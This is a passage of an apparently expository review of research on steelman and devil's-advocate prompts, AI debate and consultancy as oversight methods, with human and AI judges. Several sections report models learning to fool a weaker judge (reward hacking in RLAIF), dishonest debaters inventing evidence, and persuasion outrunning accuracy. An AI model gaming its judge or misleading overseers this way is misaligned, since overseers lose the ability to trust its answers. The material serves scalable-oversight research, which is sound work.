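People shown only the single explanation relied on it far too much. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 0.35, which is below chance. Seeing both sides raised accuracy on those claims to 0.56, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on claims where the single explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

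Which effect matters more depends on how often the single explanation is right. Let $q$ be that share. One explanation gives better accuracy than two when

$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.73q + 0.56(1-q)$$

which simplifies to $q > 0.60$. At 78%, showing both sides would cause about 11 extra errors per hundred claims and prevent about 5. Before the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passages, its verdicts were right only 59.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the break-even point. As models become more accurate, swapping a plain verdict for two opposing cases should therefore cost readers more than it did in 2023, unless it also gives them better evidence.

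For a steelman, $q$ is instead how often the user asks for the true side, which does not depend on the model's accuracy. If a coin toss decides the side, $q$ is 0.5, and the same figures predict an accuracy of 0.61 with one case and about 0.65 with both. For a devil's-advocate prompt against an answer that is usually right, $q$ is even lower and seeing both sides helps more. These predictions assume that people trust a case they requested as much as a verdict the model volunteered. If they trust it less, a single steelman does less harm than the figures suggest.

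Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy throughout. Si and colleagues converted a five-point rating to a scale from 0 to 1, and average confidence was above 0.6 even for wrong judgments. People who saw one or both explanations were less confident than those who read the passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong. This drop resembles the blanket cut in the earlier worked example.

People who saw both sides often went with whichever case seemed stronger (42% of the reasons they gave), which works only if the true side is easier to argue. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third when arguing for the claim and, correctly, that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Someone who didn't know the ranking had no way to choose between the two.

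In another 27% of the reasons, people said that the two explanations had reached the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a claim was true when it had been asked to argue that it was false. Readers could then tell which side the model couldn't defend. Current models keep to an assigned side much better when simply asked to argue it, so readers may now get this clue less often.

People were about as accurate after reading the passages as after reading both explanations. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes a claim, compared with 1 minute for the single explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages had no significant benefit. For a claim that matters, reading the sources is probably a better use of the extra time than requesting a second explanation.

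### AI devil's advocates in groups

Social pressure can make people in groups reluctant to object, but a machine can do so without risking its standing. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups decided what to do with another AI's recommendations. Participants considered the model useful for developing appropriate trust in those recommendations. That is encouraging, but people's impressions of their own trust are weaker evidence than a record of when they were right to follow the recommendations.

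Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups in which one person had less power than the rest. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, and let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group discussed two decisions, whom to promote and which contract partner to choose. The instructions steered the junior toward a different option from the seniors. Each group discussed one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a counter-argument after about every eight messages.

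All the results in the table are averages of participants' own ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Without AI | With AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the quality of the decision | 5.31 | 5.89 | Yes |
| – juniors only | 4.08 | 4.96 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | No |
| Feeling safe to speak | 5.38 | 5.65 | No |

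The decisions had no correct answer, so higher satisfaction with their quality doesn't mean they were better. There were also only 12 juniors. One said the AI brought up options the group had overlooked, while another saw little point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same. A senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but later "tended to ignore it", much as quiz takers discounted Claude.

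User satisfaction is a particularly poor measure of calibration here. Stanford University (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which chatbots that agreed too readily with people's side of a personal conflict made them more convinced that they were right, yet people preferred those chatbots. Suh and colleagues cite research on designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. These designs led to more correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but users liked the most effective ones least. A devil's advocate that users like may therefore be easy to ignore.

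*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups of the same kind. In one version, the AI posted only its own counter-arguments, which again improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell which posts came from a colleague.

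With the private channel, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, though the researchers had expected them to feel safer. Dissent was effective in Nemeth's experiments because people knew that somebody meant it, and hiding the source removes that knowledge. Seniors who have learned to skip the AI's routine objections may also skip a junior's real one.

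## Debate-based oversight with human judges

In debate, two opposing advocates answer each other's arguments before a judge decides between them, whereas Si and colleagues' readers saw an explanation for each side with no replies. AI safety researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Their experiments usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single advocate, so the results also show how people's accuracy and confidence change after hearing one assigned side or both.

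### How debate and consultancy work

In most experiments, both methods begin with a question that has two possible answers, one of them right. The judge knows less than the advocates, often because only the advocates have the source material. A typical debate has four steps:

1. The researchers assign each advocate one of the answers.
2. Each advocate writes an opening case without seeing the other's.
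3. In later rounds, the advocates respond to each other's arguments, and in some versions the judge asks questions.
4. The judge picks an answer and states how likely it is to be right.

In consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random. The consultant therefore defends the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody else points out the consultant's errors or omissions.

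Someone who reads the response to a single steelman or devil's-advocate prompt is in much the same position as a judge who hears from one consultant. The consultant's case works like a steelman of the judge's own view if it defends the judge's first answer, and like a devil's-advocate argument if it defends the other. To turn these prompts into a debate, a user would have to request the two cases in separate chats, then show each chat the opposing case and ask for a reply.

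### Why opposing advocates might help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, two AI agents compete to convince a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They argue that this should favour honesty if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an opponent will expose any claim that is easy to refute.

A debate can be short because the advocates only have to pursue the point they disagree on. Suppose one advocate says that the Sahara is the largest desert, and the other replies that Antarctica is a larger desert. The first objects that Antarctica is covered in ice, and the second answers that geographers define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. The judge has to check one definition instead of surveying the world's deserts.

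Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Suppose an advocate states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which the judge can't count by hand. The advocate must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The advocates then split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Without an opponent, the advocate could have stated the false total without having to break it down.

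The same idea can be written in symbols. Let $H$ be a check that the judge can do quickly. With one advocate, the judge accepts a claim about a question $q$ if some argument $x$ passes the check:

$$\exists x\; H(q, x)$$

With an opponent, the argument also has to survive every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

A judge who only checks whether each statement is true can accept the case for the Sahara, but the reply about Antarctica shows why it fails. Irving and colleagues show that more rounds let the same judge settle much harder questions in principle, though they treat this result as an analogy for debates before human judges.

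Economists had already studied a similar problem: how to make a decision using information from people with a stake in the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between such people brings out all the relevant facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this happens if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In a debate over which desert is the largest, an advocate for Antarctica wants the judge to know how geographers define a desert, while an advocate for the Sahara has no reason to bring it up.

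Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker can rely on a single interested party. Such a reader would notice if an essay on the Sahara gave its area but never ranked it against other deserts, and would treat the omission as a bad sign. Most people who ask a chatbot for a steelman don't know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Competition between parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed can reduce or remove the need for such knowledge. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

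The argument for debate depends on the advocates knowing the relevant facts, but two copies of one model may have the same gaps. The advocates also need a strong reason not to lie. According to Vaccari (2023), a decision-maker can rely on two informed opponents when the burden of misreporting is prohibitive. A language model, however, can invent a statistic as easily as report a real one. Debate therefore works best when the judge can check the evidence.

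The original theory also assumed that the honest advocate had unrealistic computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest advocate can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if the dishonest advocate uses far more.

Finally, the judge has to recognise a good refutation. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. The advocates' stated confidence won't help the judge much, since both sides tend to become more confident of winning as a debate goes on.

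### Early experiments with unfamiliar stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human ratings, which can reward answers that only sound true. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The advocates, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the stories and show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. They were also better calibrated after debates, with an ECE of 0.11 compared with 0.17.

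In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, so the problem was which passages they chose. Debate didn't always fix this, since in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

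With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges' accuracy was 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). People reading current models' arguments can't rely on such obvious failures.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, and they were better calibrated with debate. When judges only read the debate transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. But the judges also had software that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest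 debater could have made up a different story.

Both studies used fiction so that judges would start without an opinion. People often use a devil's-advocate prompt because they already have one.

### Judges with views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject about which people held strong beliefs. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

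Judges first said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in three rounds of either debate between two GPT-4o advocates or consultancy with one, and could ask questions in either format. The advocates had relevant sources to cite. Afterwards, judges gave a final answer and confidence rating. Each method had 448 sessions.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
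|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate but much worse after consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. Koriat and colleagues' formula separates the two, assuming that the score uses confidence as the probability that the judge's answer is right. Its first term, $c(1-c)$, depends only on accuracy. This term was 0.210 after debate and 0.240 after consultancy, so it accounts for only 0.030 of the 0.104 gap between the two Brier scores. The other 0.074 comes from the judges' confidence ratings, which after consultancy were a worse guide to whether the judges were right than after debate.

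Judges who were wrong throughout probably account for part of this. Among judges with mainstream views who started with a wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy and 10 after debate. Judges were overconfident with both methods, especially when they stated more than 80% confidence.

The benefit of debate is slightly smaller than the 10-point gap in final accuracy, because judges in the debate sessions started 1.8 points ahead. The two methods may also have had different sets of judges. Participants averaged 6.6 consultancy sessions and 8.8 debate sessions, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 took part in debates.

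Debate's advantage in final accuracy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and only the first was statistically significant. A direct test found no significant difference between the two advantages, so these results don't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly reports that people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

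### When constant opposition helps

The table gives rates, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' figures, for judges who started out right and for those who started out wrong. The last column is the starting accuracy below which each method would help if these rates applied to every group of judges.

| Method | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost | Helps judges who start below |
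|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| – consultant opposed the judge | 75% | 51% | 60% |
| – consultant agreed with the judge | 19% | 10% | 65% |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of wrong answers. Debate did better because judges gave up only half as many right ones.

The sessions in which the consultant opposed the judge are the closest to a devil's-advocate prompt. In those sessions, 74.7% of the judges who were initially wrong became right, and 50.7% of those who were initially right became wrong. Suppose a model always argues against the reader's first answer, and let $a$ be the share of readers who start out right. Opposition raises accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils:

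$$0.747(1-a) > 0.507a$$

which means that

$$a < \frac{0.747}{0.747 + 0.507} \approx 0.60$$

Whether constant opposition helps depends on how many readers start out right. If 50 out of 100 do, it corrects about 37 wrong answers and spoils 25 right ones, so 62 readers end up right. If 80 do, it corrects 15 and spoils 41, so 54 end up right. The same rule applied to models reconsidering their own answers. The judges in these sessions started just above the break-even point, at 62.8% accuracy, and ended at 58.7%.

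The 60% figure is a rough guide. People who know a subject well are probably harder to talk out of a right answer, so the loss at 80% could be smaller. The rates also differed between the two groups of judges. With an opposing consultant, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.8% to 65.4% among sceptics.

The consultant's success in persuading people was weak evidence that it was right. It persuaded people who disagreed with it 74.7% of the time when it was defending the truth and 50.7% of the time when it was not. That ratio of 1.5 matches the highest for a model in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but it justifies only a small change in belief, and many judges changed their answers completely.

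Arguing for the judge's own answer had much less effect. When the consultant agreed with the judge, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.3%. Koriat and colleagues had also found that writing a reason for one's own answer made little difference.

Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy in correcting judges who were confident in a wrong answer, the people a devil's advocate most needs to reach. Among judges who started at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33% of wrong answers and consultancy 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, those judges gave up only 13% of their right answers after debate, compared with 27% after consultancy.

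### When judges expect the model to be right

A person who types a devil's-advocate prompt has often just read the model's answer and may assume it is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied judges in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that fits one's existing beliefs and to give it more weight.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. All participants gave a first answer, then chatted with the model before revising their answer. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

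In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants who read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant benefit from the arguments. Neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time. The arguments seemed to help where the model had been wrong, without a clear loss where it had been right, but this comparison was unplanned and needs to be replicated. Si and colleagues' readers, by contrast, did worse with both explanations than with one when the single explanation was right.

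Reading both arguments also reduced people's trust in the model. On average, participants who hadn't read them multiplied the odds that the model's answer was correct by about 5, while those who had read them multiplied the odds by about 3. If a model is correct three times out of four, someone with no opinion should multiply the odds by 3, which moves them from 50% to 75%.

Yet the group that read both arguments had the worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329. The average change may have been about right while individual estimates were too high on some questions and too low on others. Recchia and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the two groups were about equally accurate but the people who hadn't read the arguments deferred more confidently to the model, which was usually right. They caution that the result may not recur with a less accurate model. Some versions of the Brier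 score count the error on both options, which doubles it, so these two scores are safer to compare with each other than with 0.25.

The arguments in this study also didn't respond to each other. In theory, debate depends on each advocate exposing what the other left out, so the result is weak evidence about debates with several rounds.

In the second study, people had more time and could check the facts. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

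After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

That would be confirmation bias, but some of the increase may have been reasonable, because a wrong answer can rest mostly on true statements, and confirming them provides some support for it. A better test would compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer. The study had only ten such people, and they were 73% accurate. That result gives no sign that seeing the answer reduced accuracy overall, but ten people are too few to rule it out.

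In the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the promise of supervising advanced AI more generally. The finding about research still matters for anyone who plans to check a steelman only by looking up the facts it mentions.

### Letting the advocate choose its side

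Some researchers object that consultancy is so weak a comparison that almost any method could look good next to it. The consultant has to defend answers it wouldn't choose, and half the answers it defends are wrong by design, so a judge who always trusts it is right only 50% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a version of consultancy that is "not weakened by forced false advocacy".

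The objection is good if the alternative to debate is an ordinary chatbot answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a consultancy judge to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Both hear from only one advocate, but the model picks its ordinary answers, so they are right more than half the time if it knows the subject.

The objection applies much less to steelman and devil's-advocate prompts, because they also make a model defend a side it may not have chosen. Standard consultancy is therefore a reasonable model of them, except that users don't assign sides at random. Someone who usually asks for the case against well-established facts will get an argument for the wrong side far more than half the time.

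In open consultancy, the advocate picks the side it defends. Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when this would beat debate. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of those in which it defended the wrong one. If an open consultant picks the right side on a share $q$ of the questions, the judges' accuracy is

$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

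In open consultancy, the model chooses which side to argue. If it is right about 70% of the time, judges' estimated accuracy equals the 70% they reached with debate. If it is right more often, they would be more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. With a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%, still well below the model's own. The estimate assumes that judges would respond to a side the model chose as they did to one the researchers assigned.

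Open consultancy helps people little when the model is wrong. The same estimate puts their accuracy at 37% on those questions, and a dishonest model could deliberately choose which questions to get wrong. Safety researchers care most about these cases, which is also where opposing arguments seemed to help most in Recchia and colleagues' first study.

A stricter form of open consultancy tries to solve this problem through training. The advocate picks a side and defends it, and its reward depends on how convincing the judge finds the case. Suppose that on one question, the best true case would convince the judge 70% of the time and the best false case 60%. With a randomly assigned consultant, the judge would be right with probability

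$$\frac{0.70 + (1 - 0.60)}{2} = 0.55$$

A trained advocate with access to these figures would always pick the true side, because that side earns a higher reward. Its choice would be a better guide than the judge's verdict. But if the false side were more convincing, the advocate would always pick that side instead. The method therefore depends on true answers being easier to defend to that judge.

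In Irving and colleagues' original debate game, the advocates choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They saw this as an advantage because nobody has to lie. Most later experiments assigned the sides so that one advocate was always wrong, which makes it easier to measure whether judges can tell which one. These experiments therefore show that two assigned advocates are often better than one, but not that debate improves on a model's own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

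## Debate-based oversight with AI judges

Training a model can involve millions of answers, far too many for people to judge, so the judge in a debate will often be another AI model. This judge will usually be weaker than the debaters, because the method is meant for supervising the most capable models. Automatic checks also can't cover everything people want from AI. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests.

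### Verdicts as a training reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes answers, a judge model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. If the score is the judge's probability that an answer is right, the judge's calibration errors become part of the reward. For a given kind of answer $x$, let $q(x)$ be the share that are right and $b(x)$ the amount by which the judge overrates them. The average reward is then

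$$r(x) = q(x) + b(x)$$

A judge's scoring error does little harm if it is the same size on every answer, because the same answers still score highest. An error is dangerous when the model can increase it by writing differently. Suppose careful answers are right 70% of the time and score 0.7, while assertive answers are right 50% of the time and score 0.8. Training will then favour the assertive answers, making the model more persuasive and less accurate. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well.

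*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether adding an opponent makes a model less likely to learn to fool its judge. The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with known answers, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to fool the judge. With a critic arguing against the model's answers, the judge stayed reliable throughout training, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and held it for many more training steps. But the researchers warn that without constraints on the model and the critic, the critic can learn to fool the judge too. These results concern accuracy, not the calibration of the judge's confidence.

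*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a badly calibrated AI judge from earlier work that believed the AI arguing to it about 90% of the time. If a judge believes true and false cases at that same rate, and half the cases are false, its accuracy is $(0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50\%$. The researchers therefore trained a calibrated judge for their next study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). According to the talk, debate was the only method in that study where a stronger advocate made the judge significantly more accurate.

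### Claims the judge can only remember

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, gave people and models the same kind of task. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the statements were that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy and that it had never sustained a fusion reaction.

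Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three rounds. Their instructions required them to argue consistently, since a model may otherwise abandon a side that the facts contradict. In consultancy, only one copy argued. The table shows the results for people, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
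|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.25% → 48.75% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The study recorded confidence but reports no Brier score or ECE. If the ratings are read as probabilities, overconfidence fell from 17 points to 10 after debate and rose from 6 to 25 after consultancy. More confident people were also right more often. Of everyone who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident.

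The improvement in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker. The debate group started 10 points lower, below chance, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differed by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

The next table shows how five models did as judges when they started with only their own knowledge. The researchers tested consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4.

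| Judge and method | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.1 → 81.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Claude's loss after consultancy were statistically significant. Confidence hardly changed after debate, even when accuracy did, so Claude went from 1 point overconfident to 6. The small open model Gemma 3 4B did much worse, with accuracy falling from 72.3% to 47.5% while its average confidence stayed above 93 in every version of the experiment.

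Much of Gemma's loss came from the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83% and 42%.

The models probably gained less than people because they already answered most questions correctly. By the rule given earlier, a judge that starts at 85% accuracy has to correct its wrong answers at almost six times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong, just to break even. After debate, Claude corrected about 18% of its wrong answers and changed about 10% of its right ones to wrong, a ratio of less than two. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers and changed 1% of its right ones to wrong.

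AI judges have gained much more from debate when the debaters could tell them something new. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with stories that the judges hadn't read, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it, as Quanta Magazine reports.

### Judges told what to believe

To get AI judges that started out wrong, researchers in the October study also told some models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody had achieved controlled fusion, and gave others the true belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

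Claude's confidence followed the assigned belief more than the truth. In the experiments with several judges, AUROC after debate was 0.83 to 0.89 for copies with a true belief, which is good discrimination, and 0.10 to 0.37 for copies with a false belief. Relying on the most confident verdicts from the second group would have selected the errors.

These results may overstate how badly a model handles its own mistakes. The prompt told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction. Even so, a false premise in a system prompt can make a model's confidence misleading as well as its answers wrong.

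### Panels of three to seven judges

Adding judges can help if their errors are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability $a$, the majority is right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

If three AI judges are each correct with probability $a = 0.8$ and make errors independently, their majority vote is correct about 90% of the time. With seven judges, this rises to 97%. At $a = 0.5$, the majority is correct 50% of the time for any odd number of judges. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain less from voting than independent judges would.

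Voting worked well for people in the October study. The researchers put participants' separate verdicts into groups of three, and majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion didn't help live groups, whose accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after a discussion, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

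The table shows the results for panels of AI judges. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels used five models and judges with different demographic profiles.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 51% | 54% | – |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 53% | 56% | – |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 53% | 55% | – |
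| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63% | 62% | – |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 7 copies, discussion | 51% | 51% | 48% |
| 3 copies, discussion with forced agreement | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| 3 mixed judges, discussion | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 7 mixed judges, discussion | 61% | 58% | 64% |

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy. This is weak evidence about larger panels in general, because the researchers gave half the panels a majority with the false belief. The majorities were always two to one or four to three, so a panel that followed its majority's assigned belief would score about 50% at either size.

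Forcing the panels to agree significantly lowered accuracy, mostly because panels with a well-informed majority gave up right answers. In the uniform panels, confidence after discussion didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.48. Discussion significantly improved the mixed panels of seven, though the study can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the demographic profiles. A designer who wants several AI judges should therefore use different models and collect their verdicts separately before any discussion.

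### Answers the judge can test

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used tasks where a judge can check an objection itself. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a computer program or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. A critic of the same strength then accepted or rejected the answer and gave reasons. The weaker judge received the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right.

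If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can check by working through the program with that input. The October judges could not check claims this way. In their debate about US policy on supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde's passenger service and the other denied that any such aircraft worked reliably, and a judge could settle the dispute only from memory.

The critic's role was also different. Unlike assigned opponents, the May critics were free to agree, which made their disagreement evidence of an error.

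The study didn't measure calibration, because the judges gave verdicts without probabilities. Its score was macro-F1, which combines performance on right and wrong answers. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict correctly, $FP$ the times it gave it wrongly and $FN$ the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 out of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 75% but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because it never catches a wrong answer.

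The table shows the gains in points, hundredths of the macro-F1 score. Each row names the stronger model first and then the judge.

| Models and task | Full debate compared with consultancy | Critic's first message compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
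| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are large and statistically significant, while those in the last two are not. In the successful pairs, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, without making them reject many more right ones. That is especially useful in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

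Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts, the successful judges did their own checking at least 90% of the time when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

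Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of capability. But a more capable judge can also benefit less from the critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without a critic. Giving the smaller judge a simpler prompt also improved consultancy, which cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points.

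The 122B model was more useful as a critic than as a lone judge. The 35B judge scored 0.661 when it saw only the answer and 0.846 when it also saw the 122B critic's first message, while the 122B model scored 0.801 judging alone. Later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit in the successful pairs, where full debate and the critic's first message led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

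### Judges with human-like personas

Rahman and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 experiment with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas matching their human judges' age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. Another copy of GPT-4o played each debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. They reported only accuracy for these judges, not calibration.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
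|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters didn't know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.5 to 8.7 points without making it judge more like the people they described. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Accuracy was almost as high when the debaters didn't know the persona, so the gain didn't depend much on them adapting their arguments. The persona may have made the judge read the arguments more critically, but the study doesn't test that.

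Both studies put beliefs into the judge's prompt, but in the October study, judges with false beliefs mostly stayed wrong. That is a reason to test the method before copying it. A designer could try personas on questions with known answers and record both confidence and accuracy.

### When the better advocate wins

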